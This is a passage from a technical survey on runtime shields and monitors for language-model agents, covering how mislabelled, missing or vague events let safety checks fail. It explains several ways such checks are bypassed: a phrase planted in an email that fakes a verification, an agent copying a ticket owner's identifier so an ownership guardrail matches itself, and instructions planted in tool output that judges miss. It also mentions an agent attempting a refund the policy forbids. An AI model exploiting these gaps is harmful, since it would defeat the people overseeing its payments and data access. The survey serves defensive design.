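Engineers who monitor remote machines have dealt with such delays for years. Kauffman and colleagues note that data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order, and that some low-priority messages arrive days after the rover sent them. They prove that reordering does not affect rules that depend only on whether certain events occur, but can affect rules of the form "A before B". The payments rule has this form, except that x also restarts it. When Kauffman and colleagues reclassified the specifications in an older survey, 56.8% of the rules that apply to a whole run had this form.

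*Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) deals with programs whose parts run at the same time, where some events have no defined order. An automaton needs a single sequence, so software has to pick an order arbitrarily, and a faulty choice can lead to a wrong verdict. A payments shield could have the same problem if its events come from an identity service and a bank on separate machines.

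### Lost events before language models

Much of the older work on missing events concerns gaps that engineers created on purpose. Checking every event slows a program down, which may make it miss real-time deadlines. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, describe monitors that switch off for a while to save time and then have to continue without a record of what happened in between.

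*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) studies a programming rule structured much like the payments rule. A program that is stepping through a collection, such as a list, must not modify the collection and then ask for the next element. If the monitor never receives the modification event, it misses the violation, just as the payments shield does after a missed x. The paper also shows how later events can make up for a gap. If the monitor receives "create", then a gap, then "update" and "next", the program has broken the rule whatever happened during the gap. This is because "update" leads to the same state from every possible earlier state except the error state, which is permanent.

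They simulated 26 rules of this sort on random sequences of 5 to 10 events, with monitors that received the length of each gap but not its contents. With a 10% chance at each event of skipping roughly the next three, the monitors detected between 60% and 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance and gaps about twice as long, they detected between 15% and 71%. These monitors reported a violation only when every way of filling the gaps contained one, so they missed some violations but raised no false alarms. For a shield, false alarms are usually preferable to missed violations, and the same paper explains how to build a monitor that misses no violations but may raise false alarms. But a payments shield that misses an x has less information than any of these monitors, because it isn't told that there was a gap.

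Shields for language-model agents use the same method and have the same problem. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refuse a tool call unless the agent has already called an authentication tool, which requires the same kind of memory as the step from q0 to q1. TemporalGuard, described in the survey *SoK* (2026), turns the messages of a conversation into propositions and checks them against rules about the past. In both systems, a wrong entry in the record of past events can change a decision many steps later.

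### Which direction of error is safe

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat the absence of a proposition as its negation. This is a mistake when a sensor has failed and the fact is unknown. Under this convention, if the labelling function for the payments rule crashes and reports nothing, the missing v labels only cause false blocks, but the missing x and pay labels let forbidden payments through.

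A general rule explains the difference. Say that a proposition p can only help a rule P if adding p to any step of a trace that obeys P always gives another trace that obeys P. Say that p can only hurt if removing p from any step of such a trace always gives another trace that obeys P. Then:

*Let P be a safety property. Suppose that the only labelling errors are missed labels for propositions that can only help and false labels for propositions that can only hurt. If the observed trace obeys P, so does the true trace.*

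Suppose, for contradiction, that the true trace breaks P. It then begins with a bad prefix of some length n. We correct the errors in the first n steps of the observed trace one at a time. Each correction either adds a proposition that can only help satisfy P or removes one that can only hinder it, so the trace still obeys P after each correction. After finitely many corrections, the first n steps match those of the true trace, so they form a bad prefix. But no trace that obeys P begins with a bad prefix, so the true trace must obey P.

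The other directions of error are unsafe. If adding p at some step of a trace that obeys P would violate P, a labelling function that misses p at that step hides the violation. If removing p would violate P, falsely reporting p hides the violation. If both can happen, depending on the trace, neither under-reporting nor over-reporting p is safe.

There is a quick test for rules in temporal logic. Rewrite the formula so that every "not" stands directly in front of a proposition, which for the payments rule means replacing "x → …" by "¬x ∨ …":

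(¬pay W v) ∧ G(¬x ∨ (¬pay W v))

If a proposition never has a ¬ in front of it, making it true at more steps can help satisfy the formula but can't cause a violation. The reverse holds for a proposition that always has a ¬. This is because ∧, ∨, G and W never turn from true to false when one of their parts becomes true at more steps. Here v is never negated, while x and pay always are, so the labelling function should report v only when it is sure, and report x and pay whenever it is in doubt. A proposition that appears both with and without a ¬ needs closer analysis.

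In Ferrando and Malvone's case study, two safety rules depend on the label for gamma radiation in opposite ways. A simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The first rule is that it must not return to base for decontamination unless there is gamma radiation, and the second is that there must be no gamma radiation at a barrel. In the example trace, the rover is at the second barrel and heads back to base, with no label for gamma radiation. The standard monitor reports a violation of the first rule but not the second. If the sensor had missed gamma radiation at the barrel, both verdicts would be wrong, since the rover had good reason to return and the radiation broke the second rule. With a false gamma label, the monitor would instead miss a needless return and raise a false alarm about the barrel. Biasing the sensor in either direction would therefore make the monitor more likely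 to miss violations of one of the rules.

One remedy, used by Ferrando and Malvone, is to replace each proposition with a pair, which for the rover would be "gamma radiation is present" and "gamma radiation is absent", and to rewrite the rules so that neither appears with a ¬. Reporting either one as true can then only help satisfy a rule. A labelling function that is unsure can report neither, and the monitor will not treat the missing label as evidence for either. The payments rule can be handled similarly. If the bank confirms at every step that the payee is unchanged, and the shield treats a missing confirmation as x, a broken connection leads to false blocks instead of missed violations. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes a related method for systems that may lose messages, which uses numbers in the messages to let the monitor establish that nothing happened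 in a given interval.

These remedies help when the labelling function can flag uncertain labels. They do not prevent confident mistakes in the unsafe direction, and requiring more evidence for v makes those mistakes rarer but causes more false blocks. The theory is of little help when errors can go in any direction. Kauffman and colleagues prove that if a channel can turn any event into any other, no verdict about a rule that allows more than one verdict is certain to be correct.

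### Why memory makes errors last

Even a low error rate can leave the shield in the wrong state for much of the time. Suppose the user is never verified, so the true state is always q0. At each step the shield spends in q0, the labelling function has a 1% chance of outputting a false v. At each step the shield spends in q1, the function has a 2% chance of outputting x, which returns the shield to q0.

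Let pₙ be the probability that the shield is in q1 after n steps. It will be in q1 one step later if it was there already and no x came, or if it was in q0 and a false v came:

pₙ₊₁ = 0.98 pₙ + 0.01 (1 − pₙ) = 0.01 + 0.97 pₙ

In the long run, this probability settles at the value p that the equation leaves unchanged. From p = 0.01 + 0.97p it follows that

p = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

So an error rate of 1% per step leaves the shield wrongly in q1 a third of the time. A rule without memory, such as one that permits a payment only when the labelling function reports v, would be wrong at 1% of steps.

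The average durations explain the result. The shield spends 100 steps in q0 before a false v arrives, and then 50 steps in q1 before an x arrives, which makes 50 steps out of every 150. The approach to this level is gradual. A run that starts in q0 has

pₙ = (1/3)(1 − 0.97ⁿ)

which is about 9% after 10 steps, 26% after 50 and 32% after 100.

If a is the chance of a false v and b is the chance of a reported x, the long-run share is a / (a + b), so it rises when payees change less often. If the labelling function reports x at one step in a thousand, the share is 0.01/0.011, or 91%. An account that always pays the same landlord has fewer chances for a missed x, but it also has fewer events that would clear a false v. Missed x labels raise the share too, because if the labelling function misses half of them, b falls from 2% to 1% and the share rises from a third to a half.

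In other automata, errors may never clear. Suppose a button locks payments on one press and unlocks them on the next, and the shield receives a label for each press. If the labelling function misses one press, the shield state becomes the opposite of the true state. Each later correct label flips both, so they stay opposite until a second error realigns them. A false press has the same effect. Because a press label can lock or unlock payments depending on when it comes, neither missed presses nor false ones are safe. If the shield instead received the label "payments are locked" at every step where it was true, it would need no memory, and over-reporting that label would be safe.

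Similarly, if the labelling function fails to recognise one recipient as external, a counter of external messages stays one too low for the rest of the run.

### Expiry and checking again

A designer can limit how long an error lasts by making verifications expire, so that the shield returns to q0 after T steps in q1, even without an x. Every trace that obeys this stricter rule also obeys the payments rule, so expiry does not reduce safety when the labels are correct. The automaton needs either T copies of q1 or a timer to count the steps.

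In the example above, a false v now keeps the shield in q1 for an average of

L = 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^(T−1) = (1 − 0.98^T) / 0.02

steps. Each term is the probability that no x has yet ended the stay. With an average of 100 steps in q0 between stays, the shield is wrongly in q1 for a share L / (100 + L) of the time.

| Verification expires after | Average stay in q1 | Share of time wrongly in q1 |
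|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 step | 1.0% |
| 5 steps | 4.8 steps | 4.6% |
| 10 steps | 9.1 steps | 8.4% |
| 50 steps | 31.8 steps | 24.1% |
| never | 50 steps | 33.3% |

At T = 1 the shield keeps almost no history, and the error returns to about 1%. But genuine verifications also expire. If the agent makes a payment about every 30 steps and T is 10, the user will have to pass verification for nearly every payment.

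Expiry also protects less than the table suggests, because payments don't come at random times. An agent usually requests verification because it is about to pay. If that request produces a false v, the payment follows within a step or two, well inside any practical time limit. Expiry is more useful against a missed x, or against a false v left over from an earlier task.

Alternatively, just before each payment, the shield can request a fresh verification from the identity service instead of using its stored state. The chance of wrongly allowing a payment is then the error rate of that one check, 1% in the example, however long the run has lasted. The shield can also check with the bank that the payee is still the one for whom the user passed verification, which catches a missed or late x. The payee must not change between the check and the payment, so ideally the bank does both in a single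 operation.

Bartocci and Grosu describe an early version of this idea. When a gap ends, their monitors narrow down their possible states using "peek events", which are low-overhead observations of part of the program's state. A peek at the payee's current details replaces a history of x labels, any of which might be missing.

The counting result of Ferguson and colleagues, which lowered the limit on external messages from ten to eight, also shows how many checks are enough. If up to l steps of a run may carry a wrong label, a monitor needs k + l reports of an event to guarantee that it happened at least k times. So if false v labels are the only errors and at most one can occur in a run, the monitor needs two reported verifications since the last payee change to guarantee that at least one was genuine, because a single report could be false.

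When the designer knows only an error rate, a second check helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the running example, a shield that requires both the stored state q1 and a fresh v would wrongly allow about a third of 1% of proposed payments, if the fresh check errs independently. The shield also has to limit the agent's retries, because each attempt is another chance for an error. If both checks look up the same wrong user identifier, they will return the same wrong answer, and the second will add no protection.

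## Where the labels of a language-model agent come from

The error rates in the payments example were assumptions. How often a real label is wrong depends largely on where the labelling function gets it. Take v, "a verification has just succeeded". It can reach the shield in at least four ways:

| Source | How it produces v | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| System record | The identity service's status field equals "success" | The record concerns the wrong account |
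| Rule applied to text | The service's reply contains "code accepted" | The service changes its wording |
| Language model | A second model reads the conversation and answers yes or no | The model misreads it or lacks context |
| Agent's statement | The agent reports that the user is verified | The agent is mistaken or has been misled |

Sources lower in the table require more interpretation to get from the event to the label, so their labels should be trusted less. Most real systems mix these sources, sometimes within one rule.

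### Records that the system writes

Every tool call leaves a structured record of the tool's name, its arguments with their declared types, and any database changes it made. A program can compare these values exactly. For example, in the simulated airline help desk of the benchmark τ²-Bench, the check on cancelling a ticket is a single comparison between the user's identifier and the ticket's stored owner.

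*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines which requirements in three policies ordinary program code could enforce. The policies are for the airline help desk, an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant that handles electronic medical records (MedAgentBench). Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that concerned the agent's behaviour, or 74%. Most of these 93 needed only a simple check before a call, and 95% needed only such a check, a fixed format, a hard-coded confirmation step or a standard reply. The other five, all medical, required a memory of earlier events or a way to track where information had come from.

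The 74% describes policies that someone had already written precisely. The same researchers reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% stated no requirements at all, while another 24% stated only general goals. Seven had rules exact enough to check. Two of the three policies come from those seven, and code could enforce 59 of their 69 requirements (86%). The medical benchmark had no such policy, so the researchers generated one with language models, and code could enforce 34 of its 57 requirements (60%). They then left out ten of the 34 because implementing them takes medical knowledge, such as which dosage units suit which drug. A programmer without that knowledge may be unable to define the labels those requirements need.

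Records can be out of date. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, reads the database just before each tool call, using read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. Its design assumes that no other process changes the data between the read and the call. An airline whose website, telephone staff and agent all edit the same bookings would need some form of locking to meet that assumption.

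Even a correct and current record may need a convention to yield a label. A daily limit on transfers depends on what counts as a day, and a payment made at 11 p.m. in New York falls on the next day in London. Ray's trusted clock determines which day applies. The convention may be arbitrary, but once it is fixed, two programs that follow it will always produce the same label.

### Rules applied to text

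Many tools reply in words, and a labelling function can search those words for a fixed phrase. Agent-C's rule for an online shop contains an example. Before the agent opens a customer's order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and the lookup has to meet three conditions:

1. Its output is not the text "Error: user not found".
2. Its output equals the identifier of the order's owner in the database.
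3. The order exists.

The first condition is a rule applied to text. If a developer changes the error message to "No matching user", the condition treats every failed lookup as a success, and this false label could permit an unsafe action. The second condition prevents that here because "No matching user" is not the identifier of any order's owner. A specification that checked only the wording would have allowed access to the order.

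Agent-C's refund rule is less well protected. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule checks the first option against the database, but for the second it only tests whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. If an agent proposed a refund to a made-up identifier containing that text, the rule would permit it, and the refund tool would have to catch the mistake. Agent-C's soundness theorem would still hold, because it covers the formula as written.

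The half of the rule that uses the database works well. In one test, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund when it had only the written policy, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a human. Across the retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

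The rule should search only the reply field of the identity service. If the labelling function looks for "code accepted" anywhere in the history, a fraudster can produce v by putting the phrase in an email that the agent reads. With the restriction, the rule is nearly as reliable as a record. Free text that people write is much harder to cover. A customer can withdraw consent with "stop", "leave it for now" or "my wife will deal with this", and no list will contain every such phrase.

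### A language model as the labelling function

A second language model usually labels free text. Alamdari and colleagues, whose soundness theorem assumes perfect labels, also measured how accurately such models label text. They had language-model agents deliver 20 packages with one truck, cook a meal in a text game, and use a thermometer in a text-based science laboratory. Each simulated world had rules about the order of actions, such as delivering package 1 after package 2. Language models then processed the logs and labeled each proposition true or false at each step. Small programs computed the correct labels from the simulation's state.

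| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The numbers are the share of correct labels. Alamdari and colleagues describe the models as very effective labellers, which fits the results in the cooking and science worlds. In the truck world, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, with little difference between models. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the similar scores suggest that something other than reading ability limited accuracy. One possible explanation is that several truck rules depend on the state of the truck, such as whether a loading area is free. That state depends on all the earlier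 loading and unloading, so even a very capable labeller cannot work it out if it reads only one step at a time. If so, the solution is to give the labeller the truck's current state.

The propositions in these worlds are also unusually clear-cut. One cooking rule forbids the agent to leave the kitchen, and the prompt adds that every "go" action leaves the kitchen, so checking for that word is enough to detect a violation. Alamdari and colleagues' customer-service examples are harder. One rule requires the agent to always greet the customer warmly, and nobody can tell from an action's name whether a greeting is warm.

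This reflects a general difficulty in measuring labellers. The correct answers were easy to obtain because a program could compute them, but a shield does not need a language model for labels that a program can compute. When a shield does need a language model, people have to provide the correct answer for each step, and benchmarks of realistic agents seldom include such answers. Ray recorded runs on AgentDojo and wanted to test judges on the individual calls, but in that setup the benchmark only checks whether an attack succeeded over the whole run. Applying that result to every call would have marked harmless steps as violations, so Ray reported no accuracy for the judges on these calls.

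A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors are false labels or missed ones. If one step in 50 is a payment, a labelling function that never reports "pay" is right 98% of the time, but the shield that relies on it never blocks a payment. Designers need separate rates of false and missed labels for each proposition.

#### Labelling and remembering

Despite these errors, the same experiments support using the language model only for labels and checking their sequence with an automaton or an equivalent formula. Alamdari and colleagues compared this arrangement with language models that read the whole log and the rules in plain English and identified violations themselves. They computed F1 scores over 40 runs, combining the share of reported verdicts that are right with the share of true ones found. Small labelling models paired with the formal monitor scored higher than the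 largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so they evidently had more trouble tracking the order of events than recognising the events.

A second experiment isolated this weakness with artificial logs whose lines read like "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Labeling these lines is trivial, so any errors come from reasoning about order. The models had to determine whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later point. Smaller models began to make errors when about ten steps separated the two events, and then fell to nearly chance accuracy. The larger models handled this simple pattern at distances of up to 1,000 steps but lost accuracy on a more complex one. An automaton with correct labels makes no such errors at any distance.

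Even a small model can be a good labeller when the question is fairly clear and the text is short. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives an example that doesn't involve shields. To find their 80 benchmarks, the researchers had GPT-5-nano decide from title and abstract which of 413 papers proposed a benchmark. On a random sample of 100 papers, the model's agreement with a human reader was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers then inspected the 301 papers the model had kept and dropped 11 that proposed no benchmark, so about 4% of the kept papers were falsely labelled. The rate of missed labels is less certain because it rests on the sample alone, as nobody went through the papers the model had discarded.

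#### Who gave the instruction?

The text of an action does not always show whether a proposition is true. A transfer of 500 dollars to Anna is fine if the user asked for it, but a violation if the request came from a web page the agent read. Ray tested whether judges notice this difference, using 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, each in two versions. The call, its arguments and the wording of the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. The declared rule was that only the user can authorise an action. A judge gave each version a risk score from 0 to 100.

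Ray reports concordance, the share of pairs in which the unauthorised version received the higher score, with ties counting as half. A judge that ignores the source gets 0.5.

| Size of judge | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tie | Scored lower | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

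The ties matter most to a shield because it turns the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. Two versions with the same score get the same label, so one of the labels must be wrong. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, this happens in at least 108 of the 123 pairs, wherever the designer puts the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter judge nearly always changed its score in the right direction, but the label changes only if the threshold lies between the two scores. All three judges are small by current standards, and Ray points out that the test isolates one cue and does not measure accuracy on natural runs.

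Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the fact the rule depends on. In another of Ray's tests, judges received only the text of an instruction, and the benchmark counted it as a violation if an attacker had planted it. Models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with the benchmark. Several planted instructions look harmless on their own, so the text alone gives a judge no reason to flag them. Ray notes that shared blind spots could also explain the result. In either case, adding more judges with the same information would do little to correct the label.

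The software that runs the agent assembles the model's input, so it can record whether each passage came from the user or from a tool. This identifies the origin of an instruction more reliably than having a judge guess it. But if the user writes "do whatever Anna's email asks", an outsider controls what the user has authorised, and somebody has to decide how far that permission extends. The shield must also connect a proposed tool call to the passage that prompted it, which is difficult once the model has mixed several sources in its reasoning.

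#### When a model also selects the rules

In some systems, a language model decides which rules apply before it evaluates any proposition. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns policy documents into checkable rules and groups them into "probabilistic rule circuits", which combine the results of individual checks under uncertainty. For each proposed action, it looks up the relevant rules and runs their checks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ShieldAgent achieved a rule recall of 90.1%.

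About one rule in ten was therefore missed. Missing a rule is worse than missing a single label, because the shield then evaluates none of that rule's propositions. For the payments agent, this would be like having no automaton for that action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* classes ShieldAgent as a probabilistic guardrail because language models retrieve and execute its rules, even though the rules themselves are explicit. A small system can avoid retrieval by checking every rule at every call. With thousands of rules in hundreds of pages of policy, that may take too much computation if each check needs a model.

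### Facts and vague predicates

Some labels record facts that someone can look up, such as whether the identity service accepted a code. If the labelling function gets such a fact wrong, better software or more careful reading can reduce these errors. The function may also have to label whether an email contains personal data, and people can disagree about that even when they have read the email correctly. For example, if the email ends with a colleague's name and office telephone number, a data-protection lawyer may say yes and a sales manager no. Further evidence will not settle the matter, because they disagree about what "personal data" covers.

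When a predicate is vague, competent people assign different true traces to the same run, so we can no longer assume, as we have so far, that each run has only one. A claim such as "the true trace obeys the rule" then has no definite meaning until someone defines the predicate precisely. Similarly, a labelling function might be 90% accurate against one person's labels and 80% accurate against another's, and neither figure is the correct one.

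This is common among the benchmarks reviewed in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. One requires the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" and another to decline requests for "private information", but neither explains its term. Two others have different rules for privacy. Under MobileSafetyBench, an agent must ask permission every time before it shares private information. Under MPCI, it may share the information in a suitable social context and must refuse in an unsuitable one. The same behaviour could therefore pass either benchmark and fail the other.

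The researchers also tried to infer exact rules from the expected answers for benchmarks that had none. They gave up, partly because of cases like one in CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that work with customer data. According to its labels, the agent should reject the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" as a breach of privacy, but answer the same question when it opens with "After assessing recent discussions". This may be a labelling mistake, but no definition of "private" based on what the question means fits both labels.

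Precise policies contain vague predicates too. The airline policy in τ²-Bench says that the agent should not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. It is unclear whether "My flight was cancelled and I've had to pay for a hotel" is an explicit request. Among the 33 requirements that code could not enforce, the researchers found four recurring themes: judgements of this kind, tone (such as staying neutral), a ban on invented information, and fixed procedures (such as obtaining the customer's details before the details of the trip). Automata handle order well, so the obstacle to enforcing fixed procedures is presumably the labels. The agent collects these details in conversation, and no tool call marks the moment when it has them.

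One way to deal with a vague predicate is to replace it with one that a program can check exactly. For example, the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The label then depends only on a string comparison, so two programs will never disagree about it. But the new rule doesn't quite match the policy. A customer who asks for "some money back" gets nothing until the agent prompts for the right word, and an agent that suggests the word to every customer has arguably offered compensation unasked.

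Another way is to write a definition, for instance that personal data means any name, home address, date of birth or account number. People can then label examples with good agreement, and the labelling function's errors can be measured against the definition. The shield protects only the items on the list.

A company can also keep several readings of a proposition. Suppose it accepts both a narrow and a broad reading of "contains personal data" as reasonable. In the rule against sending such data to unapproved addresses, this proposition can only hurt, like x and pay in the payments rule, so false labels are safe and missed ones are not. The labelling function should therefore report the proposition whenever it holds under at least one reading, which rules out missed labels under either. If the observed trace then obeys the rule, the run obeys it under both readings. For a proposition that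 can only help, such as "the user explicitly asked for compensation", the labelling function should report it only when it holds under every reading.

This gives a guarantee without first settling the argument between the lawyer and the sales manager. It causes more false blocks, since the shield now stops emails that only the lawyer objects to. It also requires a complete list of the reasonable readings and a correct label under each one. A language model may apply a stated reading fairly well, but "reasonable" is also vague, and someone in the company has to be responsible for the list.

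### What the agent says about itself

The least trustworthy source of labels is the agent that the shield is supposed to restrain. The agent's claims usually enter the labels through the arguments of a tool call, since few designers would deliberately let an agent declare its user verified.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* adds a guardrail to a tool for cancelling airline tickets. The original tool takes only a ticket number. To check ownership, the paper adds a second argument, the user's identifier, which the guardrail compares with the owner in the database. The paper makes additions of this kind to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools, and the agent fills them in. If a stranger gives the agent somebody else's ticket number, the agent could look up the ticket and copy the owner's identifier into the new argument. The guardrail would then be comparing the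 database's value with itself, so it would find a match and allow the cancellation.

In the experiments, GPT-4o without guardrails broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. With guardrails, both figures were zero by construction, because the checks that block a call also define what counts as a violation. A cancellation with a copied identifier would have counted as safe. The unguarded figures also depend on the agent, because the researchers tested whether a call broke a rule by rolling the run back and asking the model to repeat the call with the extra argument. If the model could not supply the argument, they counted the run as unsafe. The outcome remained unknown in 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

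As with the identifiers that agents invented on τ-Bench, the remedy is to take the identifier from the login session. The software around the agent can pass it directly to the check, so the tool no longer takes it as an argument and the agent can't fill it in wrongly.

Consent raises the same problem. Many policies require the user to agree before the agent does something irreversible. For its experiments, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* adds a tool named action_confirmed to the benchmark. A rule can then require a call to this tool before, say, a refund. The call reliably shows that the agent called the tool, but not that the user agreed, because an agent that misreads "hold on, how much was that?" as a yes can make the same call. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* instead describes a confirmation step in ordinary code, which the model does not start. The program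 displays the details of a cancellation and waits for the user's answer, so the label comes from the user's own input.

A designer can still let an agent's statements remove permissions, but never grant them. Since over-reporting x is safe, the shield can return to q0 whenever the agent reports that the payee seems to have changed. This may catch a change that the shield did not learn about from the bank. An attacker who gains influence over the agent could use this to block legitimate payments, but not to move money.

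### When a label becomes available

A shield has to decide before an action happens, so it cannot use a label that arrives afterwards, however accurate. Agent-C builds this limit into its rule language. A rule that requires one tool call to come before another may refer to the arguments of both calls, the output of the earlier call, and database values read just before the later call. It may not refer to the later call's output or to anything after it. The language also excludes some rules that would depend on future information indirectly, such as the negation of a rule about the past that mentions outputs.

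When an agent searches a mailbox, the rule "never open messages that contain another customer's data" needs a label that exists only after the search has returned its results. Without a filter, the data are in the agent's context by then. The designer can move the rule to a later action and forbid the agent to send anything outside the company after such a search. Alternatively, a filter can check the results before they reach the agent. It can use the search output because it acts one step later than the shield on the search itself. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* lists such a measure among its guardrails, with the example of keeping other passengers' details away from an airline agent.

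Some labels depend on what the agent does later. Under one of Alamdari and colleagues' cooking rules, the agent should take the knife only if it will chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps. When the agent takes the knife, nobody can tell yet whether it is violating the rule. The rule therefore requires a monitor to report a violation at the fourth step and no earlier. A shield for the same rule could let the agent take the knife and then, at the fourth step, refuse everything except cutting, provided there is still something to cut.

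Labels can also change in retrospect. Suppose a user passes verification at step 3 and mentions at step 9 that their son typed in the code. The label v was correct by the service's record but false under the rule's intended meaning. If the shield keeps its log, it can delete v, rerun the automaton on the corrected trace and end in q0. This corrects the state for future payments but does not undo any payments made between steps 3 and 9.

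Bensalem and colleagues base a general argument on timing, dividing the information about a run into three sets that become available in turn. The user's instructions and the policies are available before the agent observes anything. An estimate of the current state of the world comes next, followed by the actual course of events during execution. In their example, a care robot must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock without disturbing anyone during rest periods. One can check whether the plan respects the rest periods by comparing it with the instructions and the schedule. One can learn that a clinical procedure has closed room 15 only from current information about the building. One can tell whether the robot keeps to a safe speed in a badly lit corridor only while it is driving.

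From this they conclude that no single guardrail can certify all three kinds of safety, and that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers. The observation about timing is sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because their formal version allows fewer layers if one component reconstructs the three stages. A single shield can do this by evaluating each proposition as soon as the information for it arrives. The third stage also involves much less for an agent that only sends emails and edits files than for a robot, since there is no speed or braking distance to control.

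Wrong labels are a problem again in their second layer, which estimates the state of the world from sensor data and turns the estimate into a yes-or-no verdict on whether the robot may act. Bensalem and colleagues want this verdict to be deterministic, so that auditors can retrace it, and leave handling uncertainty to an earlier stage. If the estimate lists room 15 as open when it is closed, the verdict is a clear and reproducible yes, and the robot goes in.

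## Correct labels that leave out what matters

A shield can fail even when every label is true. Suppose the payments agent serves two customers at once, in sessions A and B, but the labelling function still reports only v, x and pay. In one history, the customer in session A passes verification. In another, the customer in session B does. The labelling function correctly reports v in both cases, because a verification has just succeeded. If the agent now proposes a payment from A's account, it is authorised only after the first history. The shield is in q1 after both histories, so it allows the payment in either case.

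An abstraction is too coarse for a safety purpose when it gives two histories the same labels although some action is safe after one and unsafe after the other. Correcting the log would fix a wrong label, but it would not help here because the observed trace already matches the true one. A wrong rule can be fixed by changing the automaton. For example, a designer who wants a fresh verification for every payment can redirect one transition and keep the labels. With two sessions, redirecting transitions cannot help, because every deterministic automaton that reads only v, x and pay is in the same state after both histories. It must either allow the payment after both, which is a missed violation after the unsafe history, or refuse it after both, which is a false block after the safe one.

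The shared label x also causes the shield to return to q0 and refuse A's payments when only B's payee has changed.

### Labels with a scope

The direct fix is to record which session each label belongs to and run a separate copy of the automaton for each session. Ten sessions need ten copies with two ordinary states each, whereas a single automaton would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ordinary states to track every combination. Ray's counters, one for each recipient, are the same kind of memory. The number of possible recipients may be unlimited, but only finitely many are active at any moment, so the shield can store its state.

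In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Agent-C's rule for online orders includes an ownership check, which similarly limits a customer's identification to his own orders. Without the check, a customer could identify himself correctly and then read a stranger's order.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) attaches the scope to the permission. A policy engine signs a token that names an agent, an action, a resource and a session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before each call, a gateway checks that the agent, action and resource match the token, so a token for A's account doesn't work for B's. An agent may delegate its permission, but the new token must cover the same action and resource, and it cannot last longer or allow more calls.

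All these repairs assume that the designer knows which distinctions matter. A designer who knows what a label hides but cannot refine it can assume the worst instead. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) does this for machines with continuous positions and speeds. It divides the states into a grid of cells and computes a shield for the grid. A theorem shows that this is also a shield for the original machine, because the grid model includes every move possible from any point in a cell. If a label gives the car's distance from the cliff only as "6 to 10 cells", the shield must brake as if 6 were left. The payments agent's shield would likewise refuse all payments while more than one session is open.

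### The Markov assumption

Worst-case reasoning becomes impractical when almost every action carries some small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability, and that this may rule out most actions. A probabilistic shield tolerates a small risk, so it needs the probability that an action will lead to a bad state.

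The numbers usually come from a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If each state has only one action, or if the model already includes how the agent chooses actions, the result is a Markov chain, which needs only the probabilities P(s′ | s).

A language-model agent's history is not a state of such a model, so the designer uses the abstraction φ(h), the list of truth values that the labelling function extracts from the history h. The Markov assumption is that, for every reachable history h and every action a,

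P(next state is s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | φ(h), a)

The rest of the history does not help to predict the next state once the abstract state and the action are known. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the same idea by requiring every action to have the same distribution of results after any two histories that share an abstract state.

A probabilistic shield needs state labels that capture everything relevant to an action's safety, because it looks up one number for each state and action. For example, the shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) assign each action a value for the safety objective and block actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available. If two histories lead to the same labels, but an action is harmless after one and harmful after the other, no single value for that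 action is correct.

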